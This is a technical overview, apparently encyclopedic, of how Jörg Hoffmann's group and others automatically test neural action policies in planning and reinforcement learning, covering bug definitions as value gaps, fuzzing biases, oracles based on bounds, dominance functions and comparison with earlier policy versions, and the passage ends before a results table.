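# Automatic testing of neural action policies in planning: the work of Jörg Hoffmann's group

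## What counts as a bug in a learned policy

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to choose actions that lead from a given situation to a goal. Its classic tools are search algorithms, which compute a course of action from a description of the problem. More recently, researchers have also trained neural networks, called action policies or simply policies, to map the current situation to the next action. Training does not guarantee how a policy will behave in situations that did not occur in training. Action-policy testing automatically searches for situations in which a policy does worse than it could have done.

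Jörg Hoffmann's FAI Group (Foundations of Artificial Intelligence) at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, Germany, develops methods for automatically testing neural action policies. *Debugging a Policy* (2022), by Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues, sets out the framework that the group's later papers build on. Regular collaborators include Maria Christakis, first at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and later at TU Wien; Valentin Wüstholz of the company ConsenSys; and Daniel Fišer and Álvaro Torralba, both at Aalborg University in Denmark. Much of the vocabulary, including the word "bug", comes from software testing.

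### Planning tasks, plans and policies

A planning task is a formal model of a problem. It has a finite set of variables, each with a finite set of possible values, and a state is any assignment of values to all the variables. The task also has an initial state and a goal, which fixes the values of some of the variables. Each action has a precondition (values that certain variables must have before the action applies), an effect (values that it sets) and a cost of zero or more. In a delivery task, for example, one variable holds the van's position and others hold the parcels' positions, and loading a parcel requires the van and the parcel to be in the same place.

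Most of the group's testing work concerns classical planning, in which every action has a single, known outcome. A plan for a state is a sequence of actions that leads from that state to the goal. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. The optimal cost of a state is the lowest cost of any plan for it, or infinity if no plan exists.

Planners, the programs that search for plans, struggle with the number of states. Thirty variables with ten values each already give 10^30 of them. Deciding whether a task has any plan at all is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the input. No known method is fast on all such tasks. Planners do well on many of them using heuristics, which estimate the remaining cost from a state, but they still fail on large ones.

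With a learned policy, the main computation happens during training. Each step then needs only one evaluation of the network, which is why Steinmetz and colleagues recommend policies for real-time decisions in changing environments. A policy can also generalise over a family of tasks, such as deliveries, and so act in tasks that are too large to plan for.

The group's standard test subjects, Action Schema Networks (ASNets), can generalise in this way. Toyer and coworkers introduced the architecture in 2018, and Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues describe the training in *On Picking Good Policies* (2025). Before each round, the current policy runs on small tasks to collect a sample of states. An ordinary planner computes the best action for each state, and training adjusts the network's weights to bring its choices closer to the planner's. Because the network's structure follows the relations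 between the objects in a task, the same weights can be used in a network for a much larger task of the same family. The training tasks have to stay small because the planner must label many states and can spend only seconds on each.

An ASNets network outputs a probability for every action. The testers always take the most probable action that applies, so the policy has exactly one run from any state. A single decision typically took 0.2 seconds or more on the 2022 benchmarks, and runs often had hundreds of steps. ASNets are attractive more for the size of the tasks they can handle than for their speed.

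Learned policies vary widely in how many tasks they solve. Of the policies that Steinmetz and colleagues tested, one solved all 35 tasks in the Gripper domain, while another solved 24 of 60 in Transport. A policy that reaches the goal from a task's initial state may still fail from another state of the same task. In the outline of a seminar that the group teaches, Vinzent (2026) calls neural policies "fundamentally opaque", so inspecting the weights is no substitute for running the policy.

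### Failures that no policy could avoid

Before 2022, researchers tested policies mostly by controlling the environment. In a Markov decision process, where an action can have several outcomes with different probabilities, the tester chooses the outcomes and looks for a sequence that makes the policy meet a failure condition, such as a collision. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) discusses several related tools. DeepCollision trains a second agent to change the surroundings of a simulated car while it drives, with a reward that rises with the estimated probability of a crash. MDPFuzz randomly mutates the starting configuration of a simulation and prioritizes configurations in which the policy collects little reward.

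This approach does not distinguish crashes that the policy could have avoided from those it could not. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour and the tester places a lorry across all lanes, thirty metres ahead. The car cannot stop in that distance, so it crashes whatever its policy does. If the lorry leaves one lane free and the car still hits it, the policy is at fault, because a better one would have steered around the lorry. A tester that looks only for crashes reports both cases alike, and its search may even favour the blocked road, where a crash is certain.

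Steinmetz and colleagues objected that the policy is not to blame for the blocked road. They argued that it makes sense to search only for failures if the system's design ensures that it can avoid every failure, but not otherwise. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) made the point in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, a companion paper from the same circle, with the examples of traffic that leaves a self-driving car no way out and a two-legged robot that can no longer keep its balance. They noted that earlier methods assumed a correctly designed system could avoid the failure.

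### A bug as a gap between two values

The remedy is to compare the policy with what was possible. Steinmetz and colleagues start from a testing objective, a measure that gives every policy π a value V(π, s) from every state s. Let V∗(s) be the best value that any policy can achieve from s. Then s is a bug in π if

|V(π, s) − V∗(s)| > 0,

in other words if some other policy does better from s. The size of the difference is the testing-objective gap. A bug here is therefore a state, not a line of code or a single action.

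The framework allows different objectives, and three matter most. If the objective is plan cost, V(π, s) is the cost of the policy's run from s if the run reaches the goal, and infinity otherwise. If a van delivers its parcels at a cost of 12 and the optimal plan costs 9, the gap is 3. If no plan exists from s, the policy's value and the optimal value are both infinite, so s is not a bug.

If the objective is only to reach the goal, V(π, s) is 1 when the policy reaches it from s and 0 when it does not. The expensive delivery is then not a bug, because its value is already 1, the maximum. A state is a bug only if it has a plan and the policy fails from it.

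When the objective is to avoid failure, the value is 1 if the run never meets the failure condition and 0 if it does. On the blocked road, V(π, s) and V∗(s) are both 0, so there is no bug. With one lane free, V∗(s) is 1 but V(π, s) is still 0, so the crash is a bug. Earlier testing checked only whether V(π, s) was 0.

In the group's experiments, a qualitative bug is a state from which the goal can be reached but the policy does not reach it. A quantitative bug is one from which the policy reaches the goal at a higher cost than necessary. The definition of a bug extends well beyond classical planning, because it needs only a policy that takes a state as input and an objective expressed as a value. Eniser and colleagues, who test policies in games with chance events, compare probabilities of failure. If a policy crashes in 30 per cent of runs from a state and the best possible policy crashes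 in 10 per cent, the state is a bug even though no policy is safe there. In *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026) still look for quantitative bugs, which are states on which the policy's plan is sub-optimal.

The testing objective can differ from the training objective. Testing for the training objective is natural, since it checks whether training achieved its aim, but Steinmetz and colleagues give good reasons to test for something else. A driving policy learns to avoid accidents, arrive soon and perhaps save fuel, all at once. Nobody expects it to find the fastest route every time, and a tester who reported every lost minute would give the developers many bugs of little interest. Avoiding a crash wherever possible is a far more important requirement. Similarly, in classical planning, reaching the goal is the minimum requirement for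 a policy, though one would also like its plans to be efficient. With ASNets the two objectives differ in any case, because the policies are trained to match a planner's actions on small tasks, while the tester examines whole runs, often on larger tasks.

### Good decisions that add up to a failure

Under this definition, a state can be a bug even if the policy takes a good action there, because the mistake can occur anywhere on the run that follows. If the van sets off in the right direction but takes a wrong turn ten steps later, the state from which it set off is still a bug.

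Steinmetz and colleagues considered and rejected a local definition, under which a state is a bug only if the policy's action in that state belongs to no optimal policy. They rejected it because a policy can be free of local bugs and still fail. Their example has two states, s1 and s2, and a goal. Action b leads from either state to the goal, while action a leads from s1 to s2 and from s2 back to s1. The objective is to reach the goal, regardless of cost.

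Taking a in s1 is acceptable, because a policy that takes a in s1 and b in s2 reaches the goal from both states. Taking a in s2 is likewise acceptable if the policy takes b in s1. But a policy π that takes a in both states goes back and forth forever and never reaches the goal. Neither state is a bug under the local definition, because each choice belongs to some optimal policy. Both are bugs under the definition by values, because V(π, s) is 0 and V∗(s) is 1 in each state.

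If every action cost 1 and the objective were to minimise cost, the puzzle would not arise. Going straight to the goal would cost 1 and the detour through the other state would cost 2, so choosing a would be a mistake in either state. The puzzle arises when a detour does not worsen the objective value, so it also arises under the cost objective when some actions cost 0. It comes from the Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the value of the state that follows. For the circling policy, the equation requires only that s1 and s2 have the same value. Both values could be 1 or both could be 0, but only 0 is correct. Steinmetz and colleagues point out that maximising the probability of reaching the goal in a Markov decision process leads to the same ambiguity.

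A drawback of the broader definition is that a bug does not identify the decision that caused it. *Is This a Good Decision?* (Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for classical planning. If the run from a bug state reaches the goal sub-optimally, at least one decision along it must have been sub-optimal, and a tester can check the decisions in turn. Each check is computationally hard, so defining bugs by single actions instead of whole runs would not have made testing easy. The paper proves that deciding whether a given action starts an optimal plan is PSPACE-complete, even when a plan is known to exist.

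### What it takes to prove a bug

In classical planning, a tester can easily find the policy's own value by running the policy, but the best possible value is harder to find. When the policy fails to reach the goal, confirming a qualitative bug means deciding whether the state has a plan, which is the basic problem of planning. When the policy reaches the goal at a cost of 12, confirming a quantitative bug means deciding whether a plan with a cost below 12 exists. In *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023) therefore consider recognising bugs as hard as optimal planning. This is a problem because people most want policies for tasks where planning is infeasible.

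Where planning is still feasible, a tester can use a planner to check whether the agent could have avoided a failure, as AIProbe, a tool from Oregon State University, does. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, motivate it with a warehouse robot that keeps failing to deliver packages. The robot's policy may be flawed, or a new pallet may have blocked every route. AIProbe generates many environments and tasks, runs the agent on them and gives the same tasks to a search-based planner that is independent of the agent's model. If the planner succeeds where the agent fails, the agent is at fault. If the planner finds no safe plan, AIProbe attributes the failure to the environment.

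In a grid world with lava tiles, AIProbe classified on average 6,815 of 10,000 generated tasks as unsolvable. An agent with an accurate model solved all the rest, so counting every failure as a bug would have wrongly attributed thousands of errors to it. An agent whose model left out the lava failed about 2,138 of the solvable tasks. AIProbe's verdict that a task is unsolvable is weaker than its verdict that a task is solvable, because finding a plan proves that the task can be solved. Failing to find one proves that it can't only if the search was exhaustive, and the planner had a limit of an hour and a half per configuration.

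For tasks that are too hard for a planner, Steinmetz and colleagues use test oracles, which are checks that can prove some states to be bugs and leave the rest undecided. The many bounds that planning researchers had already developed were an obvious source of such checks. A lower bound on the optimal cost is optimistic because the best plan may cost more than the bound but never less. An upper bound is pessimistic and usually comes from a known plan.

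Only an upper bound on the optimal cost can show that a state is a bug. In the earlier example, the policy's plan costs 12. If a tester finds a plan of cost 9, the optimal cost is at most 9, so the gap is at least 3 and the state is a bug, even if the optimal cost remains unknown. If the tester knows only that every plan costs at least 7, the gap is at most 5, but it could still be 0, because the cheapest plan might cost 12. A lower bound can show that the policy is optimal if it equals the policy's cost, but it can never show that the policy did badly. The same holds for reaching the goal, where optimistic methods recognise dead ends, which are never bugs because no plan exists from them.

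Steinmetz and colleagues then asked whether a second state could rescue the lower bounds. A tester often reaches a state s by walking a few steps from another state s0, and may hope to show that the gap widens on the way. For costs there are two ways to attempt this with bounds:

- The policy's cost rises from s0 to s by more than the optimal cost can have changed. Say the policy costs 5 at s0 and 12 at s, a rise of 7, and the lower bound at s0 is 4. The optimal cost can then have risen by as much as the upper bound at s minus 4. For this to be less than 7, the upper bound at s must be below 11. But then it is below 12 too, and proves the bug without any reference to s0.
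- The optimal cost falls from s0 to s by more than the policy's cost changes. Say the lower bound at s0 is 10 and the upper bound at s is 6, so that the optimal cost falls by at least 4. The policy costs at least 10 at s0, because no policy beats a lower bound. If its cost changes by less than 4, it costs more than 6 at s. Again the upper bound at s is already better than the policy.

The gap could also widen because the two costs move by the same amount in opposite directions, but nobody could show this without already knowing the optimal costs. The paper proves in general that, with the same bounds throughout, the upper bound at s alone confirms every bug that the comparison with s0 confirms. The policy's cost at s0 is never below the lower bound there, so the comparison can succeed only if the upper bound at s is below the policy's cost at s.

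With bounds alone, then, a tester can prove a bug only by finding a better solution than the policy's, though it need not be optimal. If the policy fails to reach the goal, any plan is enough, and if the policy is wasteful, a mediocre plan may be enough. Bugs are hardest to prove in nearly optimal policies, because only a very good plan can expose the remaining waste. The theorem also allows proofs from other kinds of knowledge. For example, if every action in a task can be undone and the task is solvable from its initial state, then every state reached from there has a plan, so each failure of the policy is a bug and no search is needed to prove it.

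## Generating test states and confirming the first bugs

Large planning tasks have too many states to examine them all, so Steinmetz and colleagues first use a fuzzer to generate a pool of test states. Test oracles then try to prove that states in the pool are bugs. In software testing, fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. Here the inputs are states, which the fuzzer finds by random walks through the state space.

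### Random walks from a growing pool

At the start, the pool contains only the task's initial state. The fuzzer then repeats three steps until the pool holds 200 states or five hours have passed:

1. It picks a random state from the pool and a random walk length between one and five.
2. It applies that many actions, one after another, and avoids any action that leads to a recognised dead end.
3. It adds the state where the walk ends to the pool, provided that the state passes an optional novelty filter.

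Later walks can start where earlier ones ended, so the pool can spread far from the initial state even though each walk has at most five steps. Every state in the pool is reachable from the initial state, which rules out impossible test cases, such as a van in a town that no road reaches.

The fuzzer recognises dead ends using hmax, a heuristic that never overestimates the cost of reaching the goal. If hmax is infinite, the state is a dead end. But hmax is finite for some dead ends, and these can still enter the pool.

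The novelty filter admits a state to the pool only if the state contains a value, or a pair of values, that no state already in the pool contains. For example, if some pool states have the van at the depot and others have the parcel at the station, but none has both, then a state with both is admitted. Steinmetz and colleagues also considered requiring a new single value, which was too strict in many domains, and allowing new combinations of three values, which took too long to check.

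### Steering the walks towards long policy runs

Without a bias, the fuzzer chooses among the remaining actions with equal probability. With the fuzzing bias of 2022, it first runs the policy from each state that the next action could lead to, and weights each action by the length of the resulting run. For example, if the policy needs 10, 30 and 60 actions to reach the goal from three such states, the fuzzer moves to them with probability 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If every action costs 1, a run's length is also its cost. The bias is meant to find mistakes, which may be more likely in long or costly runs, but such a run may only mean that the goal is far away.

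If the policy fails from a successor, the fuzzer immediately offers that state to the pool but gives it a weight of 0, so the walk does not continue through it. Steinmetz and colleagues wanted to avoid filling the pool with neighbouring bugs, which are less interesting than diverse ones, or with whole regions of dead ends.

The bias therefore steers the walks and also finds failures in successor states that the walks don't enter, which an unbiased walk would miss. This takes more time because the policy has to run from every successor at every step.

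### Four ways to prove a bug

Once the pool is complete, the policy runs from each state in it, and the oracles try to show that a better plan exists.

One of the 2022 oracles is Aras, a tool for shortening plans. *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search* (Nakhost and Müller, 2010) introduced it for planners that find plans quickly but with unnecessary actions. Aras repeatedly removes sets of actions that the plan does not need. It also builds a graph of states near the plan and finds the shortest path through it. Steinmetz and colleagues gave Aras the policy's plan, and any improvement proved a quantitative bug. Aras needs a plan to start from, so it cannot be used when the policy fails to produce one.

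The lookahead oracle tries every sequence of up to two actions from the test state and runs the policy from each resulting state. If two actions with a total cost of 2 lead to a state from which the policy reaches the goal at cost 14, there is a plan of cost 16 from the test state. The policy is therefore sub-optimal there if its own plan has cost 20. The oracle also proves a qualitative bug if the policy fails from the test state but succeeds from a state one or two actions away.

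The lookahead was this shallow because ASNets are slow. If ten actions apply in every state, there are 100 sequences of two actions. Running the policy for 100 steps after each sequence, at 0.2 seconds per decision, takes more than half an hour for a single test state.

Two further oracles work only in tasks where actions can be undone. One reports every failure as a qualitative bug, since every state in the pool then has a plan. The other checks for quantitative bugs by considering the way back to the old state where the walk began. Suppose the policy costs 20 from the new state and 12 from the old state, and returning to the old state costs 3. Going back and following the policy from there costs 3 + 12 = 15, so the new state is a bug with a gap of at least 5. This is consistent with the theorem that comparing two states adds nothing to bounds, because this route is a plan for the new state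 and therefore gives an upper bound of 15.

### The 2022 experiment

Steinmetz and colleagues tested ASNets policies in ten domains from planning research. They trained eight of the policies themselves and took the other two from Toyer and coworkers. They tested each policy only on tasks it solved from the initial state, so an ordinary evaluation would have counted every task with a bug as a success. The oracles had ten hours for each pool. Average pool sizes ranged from 58 states in Gripper to 186 in Floortile.

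The table shows the effect of the bias in seven of the ten domains, with the novelty filter on. It gives qualitative bugs as a percentage of all pool states, and quantitative bugs as a percentage of the pool states from which the policy reached the goal.

| Domain | Qualitative bugs, no bias | Qualitative bugs, with bias | Quantitative bugs, no bias | Quantitative bugs, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
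| Blocksworld | 8.5 | 64.4 | 33.8 | 56.5 |
| Satellite | 16.9 | 85.7 | 38.3 | 74.9 |
| Transport | 17.7 | 50.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| VisitAll | 79.9 | 86.9 | 28.8 | 23.1 |
| MatchingBlocksworld | 5.9 | 1.1 | 53.5 | 60.0 |
| Gripper | 0.0 | 0.0 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Spanner | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The figures for qualitative bugs are exact because the group could determine whether each failure was a bug. The undo argument was enough in seven of the ten domains, and for the other three the group wrote special checks that decide whether a state has a plan. The figures for quantitative bugs are lower bounds, because optimal planning was infeasible on most tasks and the oracles may have missed some bugs.

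In Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks, the bias raised the share of qualitative bugs in the pool from 8.5 to 64.4 per cent. MatchingBlocksworld, which has dead ends, is an exception, and most of the policy's failures there were unavoidable. The biased fuzzer adds failing states to the pool and may start later walks from them, which probably led to more dead ends in the pools.

Spanner offers the clearest support for the group's definition of a bug. On average, the policy reached the goal from only 3 of the 143 states in a pool, but none of the other 140 had a plan. A tester that counted every failure would have reported about 140 bugs per task in a policy that had made no demonstrable mistake. Quantitative bugs cannot occur in Spanner because every plan there is optimal. In Gripper, the policy always reached the goal but nearly always took more actions than necessary.

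The oracles' results varied widely between domains. In Gripper, Aras improved the policy's plan for 90.1 per cent of the solved states, and lookahead for 15.2 per cent. In Blocksworld, lookahead did better, improving 49.0 per cent to Aras's 20.1 per cent. Going back to the old state proved bugs in at most 5 per cent of the solved states in any domain. All the failures in Transport and VisitAll were bugs, but lookahead confirmed 97.8 per cent of them in Transport and only 19.8 per cent in VisitAll.

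In a separate run of up to 48 hours on selected tasks, Steinmetz and colleagues called the oracle whenever a state entered the pool. The biased fuzzer took longer to find its first bugs but tended to overtake the unbiased one eventually. Useful results took hours, which they considered acceptable for certifying a policy. Testing a policy that is faster to evaluate would take less time.

### Judging a run by its shape

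A high cost is a crude sign of a bad run, since even an optimal run has a high cost when the goal is distant. Replacing the policy's cost with a heuristic estimate of the distance to the goal does not help, because the estimate contains no information about what the policy does. *Action Policy Testing with Heuristic-Based Bias Functions*, a 2023 workshop paper by Schuler, Eisenhut and colleagues, found that walks biased by such an estimate did about as well as unbiased walks, and sometimes worse. In Satellite, the oracle proved 61.9 per cent of the resulting states to be bugs, against 75.0 per cent with no bias and 92.3 per cent with the policy-cost bias.

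*New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues, 2024) combined the two kinds of information. Its biases compare the policy's cost between two states on its run with an estimate of what getting from one to the other should cost. In the formulas below, the policy visits a state x and later a state y, c(x, y) is the policy's cost between them, h(x, y) is the estimated minimum cost of getting from x to y, and h(x) is the estimated cost from x to the goal. Each bias takes the largest value over all pairs of states x and y on the run.

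- The loopiness bias is c(x, y) − h(y, x). If the policy has spent 12 to get from x to y, but the way back to x costs only 1, the score is 11. The run has almost closed a loop, and in tasks without dead ends loops are the only reason why a policy fails.
- The detour bias is c(x, y) − h(x, y). If the policy spends 12 on a trip that should cost 4, the score is 8.
- The surface bias is c(x, y) − (h(x) − h(y)). If the policy spends 12 while the estimated distance to the goal falls only from 20 to 17, the score is 9. On an optimal run, with exact distances, the distance would fall by exactly what the policy spends.

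The estimates come from hFF, a heuristic that Hoffmann and Nebel introduced in 2001. It finds a plan for a simplified version of the task in which facts stay true once achieved, so its estimates are quick to compute but can be wrong.

The group also revised the fuzzer. It now gives priority to successors from which the policy visibly fails, whereas the 2022 version avoided them. To save time, it runs the policy for at most 50 steps from each successor and 200 steps in all before each move. A partial run can still reveal a failure, because a deterministic policy that returns to an earlier state will loop forever. The fuzzer had one hour to collect up to 100 states, without the novelty filter. A stronger oracle, which stores upper bounds and passes them between states, had two hours to examine the collected states.

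Eisenhut and colleagues tested ASNets policies in twelve domains and, in six others, policies built from graph neural networks, which represent a task as a graph of its objects and their relations. They measured the percentage of pool states that the oracle proved to be bugs of either kind. At least one of the new biases beat both the policy-cost bias and unbiased walks in eight of the twelve ASNets domains and four of the other six.

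The gains over the policy-cost bias were often small, and no bias was best in every domain. The largest gains were with ASNets. The surface bias raised the share of bugs from 78.2 to 88.5 per cent in Woodworking, and the detour bias raised it from 41.7 to 51.8 per cent in Beluga, a new domain based on unloading and storing aircraft parts at Airbus. With graph neural networks, the surface bias reached 45.8 per cent in the Reward domain, against 38.7 for policy cost, but policy cost remained the best in Visitall, at 59.4 per cent. The ASNets policy in Gripper, which was different from the one used in 2022, had no detectable bugs and was presumably optimal.

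An experiment that replaced the hFF estimates with exact distances led the group to doubt that further biases would gain much. With exact distances, a positive detour or surface score for a solvable state proves that the state is a bug, and if the run reaches the goal, the surface score equals the gap. Computing exact distances requires optimal planning, so the method is impractical, but it indicates how much a better estimate could achieve. In most domains the exact versions did little better than the estimates, and sometimes they did worse. In Woodworking, the surface bias found bugs in 66.3 per cent of states when it used exact distances and in 83.6 per cent when it used hFF.

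MatchingBlocksworld and Floortile, however, are exceptions. Exact distances raised the surface bias's result from 13.5 to 66.4 per cent in MatchingBlocksworld and from 3.9 to 31.4 per cent in Floortile. Both domains have dead ends, and the surface bias discards any state whose distance to the goal is infinite. Better recognition of dead ends may therefore help more in such domains than another measure of a run's shape.

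### More bugs or more varied bugs

The novelty filter had little effect on the number of bugs in the 2022 experiment. In Transport, qualitative bugs made up 56.2 per cent of the pool without the filter and 50.9 per cent with it. But the bugs became more varied. The share containing a unique pair of values rose from 37.0 to 58.4 per cent, which is expected because the filter selects for new pairs. The number of separate regions of connected bug states is a better indication of variety, and it rose from 1.1 to 5.7 per pool. A developer probably learns more from several separate regions than from one large one.

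Outside planning, MDPFuzz also favors novelty. It keeps mutated configurations that earn the policy less reward than the originals, as well as those that lead to unfamiliar sequences of states, according to a statistical model of the sequences seen so far. Its developers reported in 2022 that keeping the unfamiliar ones, called coverage guidance, helped find more failures.

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, could not confirm this. They found errors in the original code, including one that filled the pool with the final states of runs instead of the initial ones. After they fixed the errors, the version without coverage guidance found more failures in three of the four original test cases. They then reimplemented the program and ran each version for 5,000 tests in each of seven cases. The version without guidance found at least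 as many failures in all seven, and both versions beat random testing in six. Computing the coverage more than doubled the running time in every case except a driving simulator.

Both results suggest that seeking unfamiliar states does not in itself lead to more failures. The novelty filter is instead meant to make the bugs more varied, and it uses a far simpler test. Mazouni and colleagues advise against MDPFuzz's coverage model but leave open whether other forms of coverage guidance would do better.

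Two comparisons published in 2026 show how much the ranking of fuzzers depends on which failures are counted. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) ran five fuzzers and random testing for twelve hours each on three simulated control tasks. They counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded from the same start. This excludes unavoidable crashes, much as the definition of a bug does. A version of MDPFuzz updated after the replication found the most crashes on every task. Random testing came second on the simplest task and on the two-legged walking robot, where it found 8,026 crashes to MDPFuzz's 11,945.

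MDPFuzz did much worse on variety. In the driving simulator CARLA, it found 291 crashes on average, but they fell into only 2 groups when sorted by how they unfolded. Random testing found 157 crashes in about 6 groups, and a fuzzer based on a generative model found 188 in about 10. The methods also rarely found crashes from the same starting configurations, so Kang and colleagues recommend combining them.

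Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, counted the tests needed to find a first failure in policies that fail fewer than 1 in 200 random tests. In Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill, MDPFuzz needed 96 tests on average and random testing needed 2,177. In Cart Pole, where the policy balances a pole on a cart, MDPFuzz needed 2,341 and random testing needed 492.

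The rewards explain the reversal. In Mountain Car, low-reward starts surround the failures, so a search for low rewards leads towards them. In Cart Pole, every successful run earns the same reward, so rewards cannot guide the search. Lin and colleagues did better there by spreading the tests evenly but beginning with the starts a person would expect to be hardest, such as a pole already tilting fast. Their method needed 63 tests in Cart Pole but 444 in Mountain Car, partly because the Mountain Car failures were not quite where they had expected them.

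## Confirming bugs by comparing states or policies, and using the results in training

Aras and the lookahead oracle both search for a better plan from each test state, which takes time and may fail. In the same year, Eniser and colleagues proposed proving bugs without searching for a plan, by running the policy from two related states and comparing the results.

### Failing on the easier of two states

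The idea comes from metamorphic testing, which software testers use when they do not know a program's correct output but do know how its outputs on two inputs should be related. For example, a tester may not know the length of the shortest route between two towns, but does know that closing a road can't make it shorter.

For policies, the relation is between a harder and an easier state. Suppose a policy steers a car safely through traffic on a two-lane highway. If the tester removes one of the cars ahead, the same driving decisions are still safe, so the new state is at least as easy. If the policy crashes in the new state, the crash was avoidable, so that state is a bug.

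In games with chance events, the same argument works with probabilities. Suppose the policy crashes in 10 per cent of runs from the harder state and 25 per cent from the easier one. The best possible policy crashes in at most 10 per cent of runs from the harder state, and so in at most 10 per cent from the easier one. The tested policy therefore crashes more often than necessary from the easier state.

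For each test state, the oracle creates up to 500 slightly harder versions, for example by adding a car at a safe distance, and reports the test state if the policy does better on one of them. The changes have to be small because a policy that copes with heavy traffic will rarely crash on an empty road, so comparing the two would seldom reveal a bug.

The highway game was simple enough for the true bugs to be computed. A perfect oracle found 588.7 bugs on average, and the metamorphic oracle found 553.2 of them. In Lunar Lander, where the policy has to land a spacecraft and lower ground makes the task easier, a search showed that at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable.

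In *Gimitest*, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) present an open-source tool for testing policies trained by reinforcement learning, and use this method as one of their examples. In Cart Pole, they made states easier by starting the pole closer to the vertical, and found more than 100 bugs. These bugs are less certain than those on the highway, because a smaller angle does not always make a state easier. If the pole is already swinging fast towards the vertical, starting closer to it leaves less time to stop the swing.

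### Calculating which state is easier

Eniser and colleagues wrote the rules for easier and harder states by hand. For classical planning, Eisenhut and colleagues showed in 2023 how to derive them automatically from the planning task, using dominance functions, which Torralba had introduced in 2017. A dominance function D assigns a number to each pair of states s and t such that

D(s, t) ≤ h∗(s) − h∗(t),

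where h∗ is the optimal cost and s has a plan. If D(s, t) is 2, then t is at least 2 cheaper to solve than s. So if s has a plan of cost u or less, the optimal cost of t is at most u − D(s, t).

Suppose the policy solves s at cost 5 and t at cost 4, and D(s, t) is 2. The optimal cost of t is then at most 5 − 2 = 3, so t is a bug even though the policy did better on t than on s.

D(s, t) can also be negative. A value of −3 means that t may be harder than s, but by at most 3. If s has a plan of cost 5, then t has a plan of cost at most 8, so t is a bug if the policy fails there or produces a plan that costs more than 8. A value of minus infinity gives no information about the pair.

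To calculate D, a program divides the task's variables into small groups and works out how much one combination of values in each group is worth compared with another. For example, suppose a parcel has to go to the station and a van has room for everything. If the parcel is already on the van, the cost of completing the task is lower by at least the cost of loading the parcel, because any plan for the waiting parcel also works without the loading action. D(s, t) is the sum of these differences over all groups. The program analyses the groups once per task, after which comparing two states takes only a few additions.

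This is consistent with the theorem of Steinmetz and colleagues that a second state adds nothing to bounds, because the theorem concerns separate bounds for each state. The dominance function gives information about the difference between the two optimal costs, so the plan of cost 5 for s yields an upper bound of 3 for t without finding the plan of cost 3.

### Passing upper bounds from state to state

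The most direct use of dominance functions resembles the method for games. The oracle changes one variable of the test state at a time to create up to ten comparison states and runs the policy from each. It performed poorly because ASNets are slow and ten comparisons are often too few. In Gripper, it proved only 11.0 per cent of the test states to be bugs, while an oracle based on Aras proved 84.1 per cent.

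The bound-maintenance oracle reuses runs that the tester has already paid for. It stores an upper bound for every state it encounters, initially infinity, and lowers these bounds as testing proceeds:

1. It runs the policy from the new test state. If the run reaches the goal, its cost is an upper bound for that state.
2. It compares the new state with every earlier test state, in both directions, and uses the dominance function to lower either bound where possible.
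3. If a state's bound falls below the policy's cost from that state, the state is a bug. This can also expose a state that the oracle examined much earlier without result.
4. It passes each improvement back along the policy's runs. If the policy spends 8 to get from s to r, and the bound for r falls to 9, then s has a bound of 17.

The same store can also hold upper bounds from any other source. Eisenhut and colleagues added a short lookahead search guided by hFF. They also built a combined oracle that runs a slower search only when the stored bounds don't prove a bug. The slower search is Aras if the policy has found a plan, and a greedy planner otherwise. A better plan for one state can then lower the bounds of many others.

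They tested the oracles on all ten domains from 2022 except Spanner. The combined oracle was at least as good as each of its two components in every domain and better than both in five. In VisitAll, the bound-maintenance oracle with a short lookahead proved 63.7 per cent of the test states to be bugs, and the combined oracle proved 82.0 per cent. Stored bounds also helped the search confirm more bugs. In Gripper, a lookahead of 100 states with stored bounds confirmed 84.0 per cent, against 64.0 per cent for a plain search of 1,000 states.

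Bound maintenance also tended to find bugs sooner. In Blocksworld, Scanalyzer and Transport, a search-based oracle eventually found more bugs but took over half an hour to catch up. This matters to a developer waiting for the first few bugs to examine.

Blocksworld was the only domain where the combined oracle did worse than another oracle, with 34.7 per cent against 59.7 per cent for the 2022 lookahead. Dominance alone proved no bugs there.

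### Comparing a policy with its own earlier versions

The training program can save the network after every round, which produces many policies besides the one the developer finally uses. Sievers and colleagues use these saved policies as competitors. If any of them reaches the goal from a state at a lower cost than the policy under test, the state is a bug. This method needs no dominance function, because the cost of the competitor's plan is an upper bound on the optimal cost.

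Sievers and colleagues chose 20 competitors from 240 saved ASNets policies. They kept the selection large because a policy that is poor on average may still do well where the tested policy fails. To save time, the oracle tries at most five competitors per test state and gives priority to those that have exposed the most bugs per run so far. It also stops a competitor's run once the run's cost reaches the tested policy's.

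An extended version also starts competitors from intermediate states on the tested policy's run. If a competitor does better from such a state, every earlier state on the run is a bug too, because following the run to that point and then switching to the competitor would have given a better plan. The oracle works backwards from the end of the run, where the remaining distances tend to be short, and tries a competitor at each state with 30 per cent probability.

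The extended version also stores upper bounds and passes them backwards along all the runs, including the competitors', so even a run that fails to reach the goal can help confirm a bug. Suppose the tested policy gets from s to r at a cost of 8 and from r to the goal at a cost of 12, for a total of 20. A competitor gets from s to r at a cost of 5, but then goes round in circles and never reaches the goal. Since r has an upper bound of 12, s has one of 5 + 12 = 17. This is below 20, so s is a bug.

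The experiment used ten domains from the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. For six of these domains, the table gives the percentage of test states that each oracle proved to be bugs, with separate figures for states on which the tested policy failed and states it solved. "Earlier" is the best oracle of 2023, "comparison" is the extended policy comparison, and "combined" uses both, with shared bounds.

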